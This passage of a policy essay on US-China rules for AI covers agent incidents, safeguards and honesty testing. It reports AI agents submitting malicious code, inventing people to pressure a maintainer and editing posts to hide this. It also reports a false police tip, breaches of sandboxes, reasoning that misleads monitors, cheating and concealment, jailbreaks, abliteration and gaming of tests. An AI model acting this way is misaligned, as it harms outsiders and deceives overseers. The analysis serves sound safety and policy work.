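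In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

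Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four other, more mundane kinds of breach: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

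The Philadelphia police took one of these cases more seriously. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, posing as someone who might know about the case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police heard nothing from the company for months.

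These cases would not all count as breaches under the same rule. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment. The AISI agents did not need to break out, because the institute had opened the connection, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In Claude's four break-ins, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. An inspector would have to decide whether the AI had ignored a limit or its operator had described the limit wrongly, and a government accused of an attack would have reason to claim the latter.

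Detection was slow even for owners with complete records. The AISI agents were active from July 25 to July 28, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. A rival government without access to the logs would probably learn of such an event only from its victims.

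### What the replays add

The institute then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked. On long tasks, an agent continues from a summary of its earlier work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model resume the task, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

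After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Operators would normally put such an instruction in the system prompt, where it might work better. But six of the seven models the researchers tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, so asking a model about its limits is a poor way to find out whether it will stay within them.

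Mythos 5 often justified the attack with bad arguments. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI planted by the testers because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the view that the target was simulated. They interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task. Such reasoning also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's part in the company's own incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

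To see how common the behavior was, they ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with an assigned target and a tempting outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
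| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might go ahead. Opus 5.5 cited the limits of its task, which is the desired behavior, but test awareness makes its score hard to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples, while the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. It stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so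 it might behave better when it believes the people are real.

Models that exceed their limits may also conceal it. The UK institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A government that wants its agents to stay within limits therefore also needs the rule on honesty to overseers.

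### Chinese evidence

The models in these incidents were all American, but that is little evidence about Chinese models, because Chinese developers publish much less about their tests. Chinese officials share this concern. The 2025 version of TC260's safety framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The 2026 version covers three of the four parts almost directly, through its warnings about unauthorized permissions, outside resources and models that disabled a shutdown script.

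Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested for some of this conduct. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones for risks that include self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. In its July 2025 results, no model was in a red zone. Most were in the green zone for self-replication, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. A 2026 update added a self-replication scenario with limited resources. The results are too old to describe current models, but they are useful as evidence that a state-backed Chinese laboratory and a British government institute have separately built tests of whether AI stays under its operators' control. Negotiators could start by comparing those tests.

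### When the owner orders the attack

The rule's weakness is that the owner sets the limits. If an intelligence agency ordered an AI to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invent people to vouch for it, the AI would be doing what Mythos 5 did in July, but within its assigned limits. In MacAskill and Davidson's example, country B fears that country A's leaders will order their AI to depose B's government, and the AI's perfect obedience to those leaders would not reduce that fear.

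B still benefits if A's systems reliably stay within their limits, because an attack by one of them is then almost certainly A's decision, and B can hold A responsible. The incidents of 2026 make it easier for a government to blame an attack on a malfunction and harder for its rival to know whether to retaliate, and in a crisis that uncertainty could be dangerous to both.

A stronger version would add a floor, meaning a short list of acts that an AI refuses whoever gives the order. It might never disable the means of shutting it down, never copy itself to computers its operators can't reach, and never launch a nuclear weapon without a person's decision. These items protect the owner too. A general planning a coup might want to lock the civilian leadership out of the army's AI, and a floor would deny him the option. Both governments have reason to want limits that no single official can remove,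 much as they want more than one person involved in a nuclear launch. (A floor that forbids attacks on the rival is a different and harder rule, because it protects the other side.)

An AI that refuses some orders can still be under human control as long as its refusal is passive, meaning that it declines openly and does not resist when its operators switch it off or retrain it. Evidence on whether refusals stay passive is mixed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four models in the role of coding assistants at an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two Claude models often refused to take part. In the whistleblowing test, by contrast, Claude went on acting after its objection had failed. Anthropic has also collected simulated cases in which agents altered records or hid code changes, sometimes against a user's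 instructions.

Governments may also want to keep emergency exceptions. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that its forces could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, and a state with similar fears might not want its AI to wait for orders from people who could be dead. By most accounts, Perimeter left the final step to officers in a bunker, so such an exception need not remove people altogether.

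The most serious objection is that a state can remove any floor by retraining its own model. A floor still makes a breach harder. An official who could otherwise type a single sentence would need time and engineers willing to alter the model, and the new version would differ from the one inspectors saw. A determined government could manage all of that, but a plotter inside it might not.

### What it means for a human to decide

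Both governments have already endorsed human control of force in general terms, for nuclear weapons in 2024 and, by an American account, for military decisions made with AI in November 2026. But a person can be involved in at least four ways:

- A person approves each strike, and the weapon does nothing until then.
- A person supervises and can cancel a strike, but it goes ahead if nobody intervenes.
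- A person sets rules in advance, such as the type of target, the area and the hours, and the AI picks individual targets within them.
- A person approves a plan that an AI wrote, including its list of targets.

Existing policies leave most of these questions open. A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't oblige anyone to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, China listed several defining features of the weapons that concerned it, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A weapon with a working off switch would not fit that description. Each government could therefore promise human control and still keep nearly every system it wants.

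Speed is the main pressure against the strictest version. If a ship detects ten missiles 30 kilometers away, each flying one kilometer per second, an officer has 30 seconds to approve ten interceptions, or three seconds for each. Nobody can weigh evidence in three seconds, so the officer would either approve everything or lose the ship. Jamming adds to the pressure, since a drone that has lost radio contact must either abandon its mission or finish it alone. If one army lets its weapons continue without contact, the other has a strong reason to do the same.

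The rule therefore has to vary with the use of force. Shooting down incoming missiles kills few people by mistake and leaves no time for human approval, so rules set in advance may be enough. An attack on another country's territory or nuclear forces usually allows minutes or hours, so a person could approve each one. For those attacks, drafters could require the AI to release no weapon without the recorded approval of a named person, to treat silence or a lost connection as a refusal, and to show that person how uncertain the target's identification is. The last requirement matters most when an AI has written the plan, because a commander who sees only its conclusions may approve them without making a real decision.

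Experiments with simulated crises suggest why an AI's advice needs that scrutiny. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attack was rare. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive under a deadline. This is worrying because the usual argument for handing decisions to machines is that deadlines are short.

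Earlier models behaved similarly. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that all five models tested tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. In both studies the models were playing a game with no real victims, and they may have treated it as a game, just as Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as part of an exercise. Newer models could also behave differently. The results can't show how an AI would act in a real war, but a commander with three minutes to decide would have little chance to check whether the system recommending a strike had ever recommended backing down.

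## Refusing help with weapons, cyberattacks and overthrowing governments

An AI that stays within its owner's limits can still do great harm if the owner or a customer asks for it. Rival governments can agree on some refusals much more easily than on others. Both want AI to refuse to help a private person make a biological or chemical weapon. Agreement on cyberattacks is harder because both governments fear them but also carry them out. Agreement is hardest on overthrowing foreign governments, because the users most able to do that are states.

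### Biological and chemical weapons

An epidemic that began in a home laboratory in one country would soon reach the other. For this reason, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay copied on QOSHE, argues that neither country benefits from a race in which either one's models could cause a catastrophe anywhere. Each government wants its own AI to refuse to help with biological weapons whatever its rival does, and wants the rival's AI to refuse too, so the rule is close to harmony. Each has slightly less reason to care about the rival's AI when it comes to chemical weapons, since a gas attack stays in one place. But an attacker in Chicago can download a Chinese model, so Washington still wants that model to refuse.

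Refusals depend partly on filters outside the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on one of its models, describes one such filter. A program compares each question with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and 11 written safety standards to a second model, and the service can withdraw the answer if that model finds a violation.

On DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions, R1 alone gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time. Adding the filter cut this to 8.5% and raised the share of questions rejected from 5.6% to 27.3%. The questions also covered subjects such as gambling and marriage ethics, so these figures are weak evidence about weapons in particular. A skilled chemist can also get past a keyword list by asking about one step of a process without using any listed word.

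Stricter filters interfere with legitimate work. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a test that scores models on both refusing dangerous biology questions and answering safe ones, since nearly all use of AI in biology is legitimate. A model that refused every question would pass a test that measured only refusals, but it would be useless to a vaccine laboratory.

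Uplift is harder to measure than refusal, because it depends on what people manage to do with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory, without a teacher, on five tasks that simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

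Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and a larger share of the group completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

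So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They caution against treating the results as a worst case, since models are improving and a real attacker might be better at using them.

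The trial included Claude Opus 4. According to Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic had released the model under stricter safeguards because it could potentially help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic has since become more worried, and its September 2026 system card treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its risk threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

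Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that AI agents can already choose and operate some specialized biological software, which may lower the expertise an attacker needs. (The forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders.) But considerable practical obstacles remain. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the finding that nobody knows how much these abilities raise the real-world risk.

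Rivals can agree on this refusal without settling how large the uplift is. If it is small, they will have inconvenienced some biologists, but if it is large, they may have prevented an epidemic. Chinese institutions are also measuring the danger. The Shanghai AI Lab found biological and chemical risks in most of the 18 models it tested in 2025, according to QOSHE. Concordia AI reports that the state think tank CAICT added misuse in dangerous domains to its safety benchmark in February 2026.

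### Cyberattacks

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Chinese entities could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure, and that China's leaders have the same fear about the United States. Both countries run offensive cyber programs and will not give them up. ARI's *AI safety research highlights of 2025* (2025) mentions an allegedly state-backed espionage campaign that attackers carried out largely with AI.

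One compromise is to deny help only to users who do not work for a state. Both governments lose money to ransomware gangs, and neither gains much from letting its AI help gangs in its own country. But the rule would still allow help with the state operations that each government fears most from the other. It would only reduce crime and the risk that a criminal attack is mistaken for an act of war when tensions are high.

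It is also difficult to say what a model should refuse, because a defender often has to build the same working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) as an attacker to find and fix the flaw. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, safety restrictions on other models hindered the victim. Hugging Face turned to commercial American models to investigate, but Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that they refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model.

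Whether a model refuses a request can depend heavily on how the request is worded. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits without any stated bad intent.

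If the purpose is unclear from the task, the model has to know who is asking. There are several ways it could find out:

- The user can tell it. This is nearly worthless, since a criminal can claim to be a security researcher as easily as a researcher can.
- The developer can check a customer's identity and employer, then relax the filters for that account. Hall quotes a Cambridge researcher who says that some providers already offer special access for defensive work, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.
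- The developer can supply a government with a separate version on the government's own network. The contract then establishes who the user is, and the model does not have to guess.
- The user can prove control of the target, for example by placing an agreed file on the server. This replaces the question of identity with one of consent.

The last method works best for ordinary companies because it needs no list of trusted people. It can't cover a researcher studying widely used software that belongs to someone else, so developers would still need approved accounts.

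The United States and China are both already moving toward restricting some AI models to approved users. MacCarthy describes a de facto American licensing system in which officials use export controls to decide which models are open to the public and which are limited to approved users. He reports that China is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. The two governments could agree on minimum identity checks without telling each other whom they had approved.

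An agent working for a verified user may still follow someone else's instructions. In agent hijacking, which CAISI also calls indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. The agent may then steal files for the attacker while it works for an approved customer. A rule that depends on who is asking therefore also requires agents to distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read.

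States also blur the line between private and official hackers. A ministry can hire a contractor or tolerate a gang that attacks only foreigners. If the rule covered only non-state users, governments would be tempted to vouch for such hackers and later deny any connection with them. Making governments answerable for anyone they vouch for could reduce the temptation, but the victim would still have to trace the attack to that user, which is often hard.

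### Coups and foreign governments

A rule against helping to overthrow governments protects a country's own government against a coup and also protects foreign governments. The chances that rival powers will jointly endorse these two protections are very different.

Coups have often failed because people refused orders. MacAskill and Davidson cite the Soviet special forces who declined to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering in 1991. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also cites the South Korean commanders who disobeyed orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. If AI replaces soldiers and officials, nobody may be left to refuse, so Forethought wants the models that governments use to have at least some guardrails against helping with a coup.

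A broader proposal, associated with Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is law-following AI. Forethought summarizes it as training government AI systems to follow the law instead of just following instructions, and lists open questions, including which laws should count, how an AI should judge whether an act is likely to break them, and in what settings the duty should apply. A more modest version would only require the AI not to help undermine the constitutional order.

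China and the United States could both accept a modest rule that AI must not help anyone seize power unconstitutionally, since each would apply its own constitution at home. China's constitution makes Communist Party leadership a defining feature of the system, while the American one divides power between elected branches. The two governments would not have to agree about democracy for the AI in each army to refuse to help a rebellious general. Each also has some reason to want the other's AI to refuse, because a coup in a nuclear-armed country endangers its neighbors and rivals.

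Refusing to help with a coup is harder when the plotters hold legal office. The Soviet plotters of 1991 included the vice president and the defense minister, and the South Korean crisis began with the president. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a head of state who gives an order that may or may not be legal, and the branches of government disagree about it. If nobody has tested how the army's AI would respond, the uncertainty may encourage the factions to fight. They suggest settling the principles before a crisis and testing the AI against thousands of scenarios. That would help in a country with independent courts, but a leader who controls the courts or the legislature could first make a coup lawful.

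The wording also has to distinguish the use of force from political opposition. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models already refuse most requests for help with lawful political activity in China. If "overthrowing the government" included organizing a petition, an agreement would give international approval to censorship. A rule that covered only seizing power by violence, or by taking control of the armed forces or their networks, would partly avoid this problem.

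For foreign governments, the question of whose law should count is much harder.

| Law that country A's AI would follow | Effect on a plan to depose B's leaders | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A's own law | Often allows it, if A's leaders authorize it properly | B gains little protection |
| B's law | Forbids it | A's army would never obey B's lawmakers |
| International law | The UN Charter bans force against another state's political independence | States disagree about self-defense, and about cyberattacks and propaganda |
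| A short list of acts written for the purpose | Forbids whatever is on the list | Both governments have to agree on the list |

American law, for instance, lets a president authorize covert operations to influence foreign governments. An AI that followed American law perfectly could therefore help with such an operation. Law-following AI mainly protects citizens against their own government and does little to protect country B.

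The short list is the most promising option. It might forbid an AI from planning the killing or capture of a foreign head of government, inciting a mutiny in a foreign army, or seizing control of another state's nuclear command. MacAskill and Davidson similarly propose a jointly negotiated constitution with limits on foreign interference, though they don't specify which acts it would forbid.

The list would create a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's leaders want the protection of the rival's promise but would rather not be bound themselves. Forethought cites reports that Claude was involved in the American raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped select targets in the fighting with Iran. A government that has used AI this way will want large concessions before it agrees to stop.

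The list is also hard to apply in war. An attack on an enemy's headquarters may kill its leaders even if the purpose is to stop an invasion, and neither army would accept an AI that abandoned the attack for that reason. Drafters could limit the list to peacetime, but then a government could end its obligations by starting a war.

Governments would much more easily accept an AI that warns against a harmful plan but doesn't refuse to help. In another of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, a head of state asks an AI chief of staff to plan the seizure of part of an allied country. One version of the AI praises the plan and begins work, while the other warns of major problems and urges the leader to think it through. Every government benefits from an adviser that points out its mistakes, so each has a reason to want such warnings from its own AI. The warnings would protect the allied country from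 a rash decision, but not from a leader determined to go ahead.

### Exemptions for the state

Governments will want to exempt their own services from all three refusals, but this would weaken some much more than others. It would weaken the refusal on biological and chemical weapons least, because most of that refusal's value comes from stopping private individuals, and treaties already prohibit states from making these weapons. Military laboratories that develop vaccines or protective equipment need an exception, which could cover named institutions. For cyberattacks, the exemption would remove about half of what each side wanted. A rule against deposing foreign governments would have almost no effect, because it would no longer bind the users most able to depose them.

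Domestic controls on these exemptions are weak in the United States. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time, governs autonomous weapons, and that no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. Companies can do little to check how agencies use their models, because government contracts often bar them from keeping data.

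Chinese arrangements are harder to see from outside, and China and the United States disagree about the basic facts. In June 2025 an unnamed American official accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services. A Chinese Defense Ministry spokesman called this slander (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). The House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese models (2026) includes an annex on the Chinese army's cyber force and Z.ai, which it calls by its earlier name, Zhipu. Z.ai denies military ties, according to the Future of Life Institute.

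An honest agreement would state the exemptions. If both governments write in their texts that intelligence services may use AI for cyber operations, neither can later call that use a breach, and their remaining promises are more credible. If they left the exemptions out, each would be left to assume that the other had exempted everything.

### Open-weight models and the DeepSeek tests

Users of an open-weight model can run it without its filters, retrain it, or remove its refusals with abliteration, a technique that finds and suppresses the internal signals associated with refusing. The developer can't see this happening or take the model back.

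The best-known official comparison of American and Chinese safeguards concerns DeepSeek. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It reported two results that others have quoted widely:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
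- With a common jailbreak, meaning a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.

Only the second figure is relevant to refusal. The first measures hijacking, in which the user is the victim, though people sometimes quote it as a measure of how readily DeepSeek helps criminals. The first figure is also a ratio, so it would be the same whether the rates were 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%.

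CAISI had an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and its parent department promotes American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". CAISI's method may also have affected the size of the gap. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models, so the tests did not include DeepSeek's filter. Customers of DeepSeek's service would probably have seen more refusals, but a criminal could download the same models.

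DeepSeek itself reported that R1 gave far more unsafe answers without the filter, and it advised other developers to add a similar one. Open Source For You's *R1 And Qwen2.5 Models Susceptible To Malicious Jailbreaks, Says DeepSeek* also quotes a warning from a standards body under China's internet regulator that publishing model weights makes it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". An American interest in the result is therefore a reason to doubt the exact figures more than the weakness itself.

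Chinese replies to such American claims have mostly addressed the motives behind them. *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues* (Zhou, 2025) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman objected to stretching the concept of national security when American agencies banned DeepSeek from official devices, months before the tests. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a translated American think-tank report on Chinese AI, and its Chinese editors argue that such threats are used to lobby for suppressing China. Tests by Chinese institutions would be a more useful reply. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which tests models from 15 developers in China, the United States and elsewhere for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

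Chinese companies publish few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine leading developers. The companies may have run other tests privately.

Newer Chinese models have improved on some of these measures. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. The comparison again favored the American models somewhat, because they ran with their companies' filters on. CAISI graded only whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct, so the results don't measure uplift.

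AI models are also becoming more capable of cyberattacks. In July 2026, British and American testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

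Better refusals in a model with published weights mostly stop careless or unskilled misuse, because serious attackers can remove them. The risk from those attackers depends on how much the model can help once its refusals are removed, which CAISI did not test for GLM-5.2. A joint rule would therefore have to apply before publication, requiring developers to test a copy with its refusals removed and to keep the weights private if that copy would help attackers too much.

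Such a rule would affect the two countries unequally. Hall reports that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. The House committee describes open-weight release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Beijing could see a limit on publication as an attempt to protect American companies. But China is reportedly moving toward closed models itself, which suggests it might accept a limit for the most capable systems.

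MacCarthy proposes that a neutral standards body set tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and that the United States require cloud companies and model-sharing sites to host foreign open-weight models only if they pass. That would keep models that fail away from most ordinary users. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. His objection is weaker against a rule that binds both countries, but it still applies to developers in third countries and to capable models that people have already downloaded.

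## Turning a behavior into a rule that can be tested

Two governments that both want honest AI could still disagree about whether a particular model had been honest. To settle such a disagreement, they need a clause that specifies who and what it covers, which act it forbids, and how many failures are too many. The table gives terms for one narrow example: *the model does not give false answers to accredited inspectors about its instructions or past actions.* The numbers are illustrative.

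| Question | Terms for the example |
|---|---|
| Which systems? | Those on an agreed list, each defined as the model plus its system prompt, filters, tools and settings |
| Toward whom? | Inspectors with a digital credential that both governments have approved and the system can check |
| In what situations? | During an inspection, in English or Chinese, on agreed categories of question |
| What is forbidden? | An answer that contradicts the record of the system's instructions or actions |
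| What exceptions? | It may decline to discuss listed secret subjects, in a fixed form of words, but may not answer falsely |
| How do testers measure it? | 10,000 staged inspections, with each answer compared to a log |
| What counts as failing? | More than four false answers, in each of two rounds with different cases |
| What happens after an update? | A full retest if the weights change, and a shorter one if only the prompt, filters or tools change |

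The clause counts honest mistakes as well as lies, because nobody can directly observe whether a model meant to deceive. Testers can still look for deception by comparing error rates. If a model misreports 0.1% of its harmless actions but 3% of the actions it had a reason to hide, carelessness is a poor explanation for the difference.

The clause covers "past actions", but a model retains nothing between conversations unless its operator saves a record, and an agent on a long task may work from a summary of what it did earlier. Either could truthfully answer that it doesn't know what it did. The operator therefore has to keep complete logs and let the system read them during an inspection. Otherwise a government could defeat the clause by deleting the logs.

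A true answer can also mislead. An agent that erased evidence while servicing a computer could accurately report that it had done maintenance. A ban on "misleading" answers would bring back the arguments the clause should avoid. Inspectors could instead ask for complete lists, such as a list of every outside computer the agent contacted, and count an omission as a false answer.

A separate sentence should commit the government not to order or train a listed system to lie, and to withdraw any version that fails the test. A failed test would then be a fault to correct, while continuing to use the failed version would be a breach. Without that distinction, an unexpected training error could end the agreement.

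### Staging an inspection

Testers need cases in which they already know the right answer. They could create them as follows:

1. They give the system instructions and a task, and log everything it does.
2. In half the cases they give it something to hide. For example, the system prompt tells it to conceal an instruction, or the task tempts it to exceed its permissions.
3. Someone with valid credentials questions it, varying the wording.
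4. One grader from each country compares the answers with the log, without seeing the other's grades.

Testing matters most where there is something to hide. A model that accurately reports a routine file transfer may still lie about a forbidden one, so a rival would learn very little from 10,000 accurate answers about routine transfers.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails each of *n* independent tests with probability *p*. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a perfect score less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the cutoff, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small.

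After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the model performs 10 million relevant tasks a day, that rate would mean 10,000 daily failures. Testers would need 30 million tests without a failure to lower that upper limit to one a day.

The example clause is easier to support than a general promise of honesty because it covers fewer conversations. If inspectors ask 2,000 questions a year, a 0.1% rate means two false answers. Even two could be serious, because a system that lied selectively would give them where they did the most damage.

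Allowing no failures at all produces many false alarms. If the agreed limit is 0.1%, for example, a careful developer who has reached 0.01% could still fail the test.

| Test | Chance that a model at the limit passes | Chance that the careful developer's model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cases, no failures allowed | 5% | 26% |
| 10,000 cases, up to four failures allowed | 3% | 0.4% |

The larger test is better on both counts. The difference matters more when updates are frequent, because each retest can produce another false alarm. With weekly updates, the careful developer would have about a 17% chance of failing the larger test at least once in a year. Requiring a second failure on new cases cuts that to less than 0.1%, but it raises the chance that a model at the limit escapes detection from 3% to about 6%.

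Developers could also exploit chance. If a developer submits 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, and each takes one round of the larger test, there is about a 45% chance that at least one passes. The agreement should therefore require developers to register each version before testing and report every attempt. It should also allow urgent security fixes to take effect immediately, with a retest within days, because neither government will leave a known vulnerability open while it waits for inspectors.

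### Tests that resemble each other too much

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent tests, and real tests rarely are. Writing 3,000 separate scenarios is slow, so testers might write 100 and phrase each one 30 ways. If a model always behaves the same way across the wordings of a scenario, they have effectively run only 100 tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 3%.

The usual case lies in between. If each scenario has *m* wordings and their results have a correlation of ρ, *n* tests give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 30 wordings and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 441 independent ones, which raises the possible failure rate to 0.7%.

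Claude's four break-ins in 2026 show that failures can cluster. Anthropic found that all of them occurred in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. A tester who sampled only other evaluations would have found none of them, however large the sample. Even a random sample of 3,000 of the 141,006 runs in the company's first review would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the three break-ins found there.

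Test cases may also fail to represent what inspectors care about. If one question in 10,000 concerns a secret operation against the other country, and the model lies every time it gets such a question, its overall failure rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the agreed limit. Separate limits for each category of question would expose these lies, but inspectors would have to run the full test once per category. Separate limits would not expose a hidden loyalty triggered by a password, because random questions will almost never contain the password.

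### Training to the test

Once a test matters, developers have a reason to raise the score by any available means. Bucknall and colleagues cite research showing that overlap between a model's training data and its test data inflates the score. This can happen by accident if test questions reach the internet and a developer collects them for training. A developer can also do it deliberately, by training the model on thousands of staged inspections until it recognizes the format and answers correctly in that format.

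Keeping the cases secret helps only the first time they are used, because when inspectors run them on the other side's computers, the owner can record them and use them to train the next version. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of test environments that keep the questions private. Until such methods are reliable, inspectors should use each case only once, so both governments must keep paying people to write new ones.

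### Differences between languages

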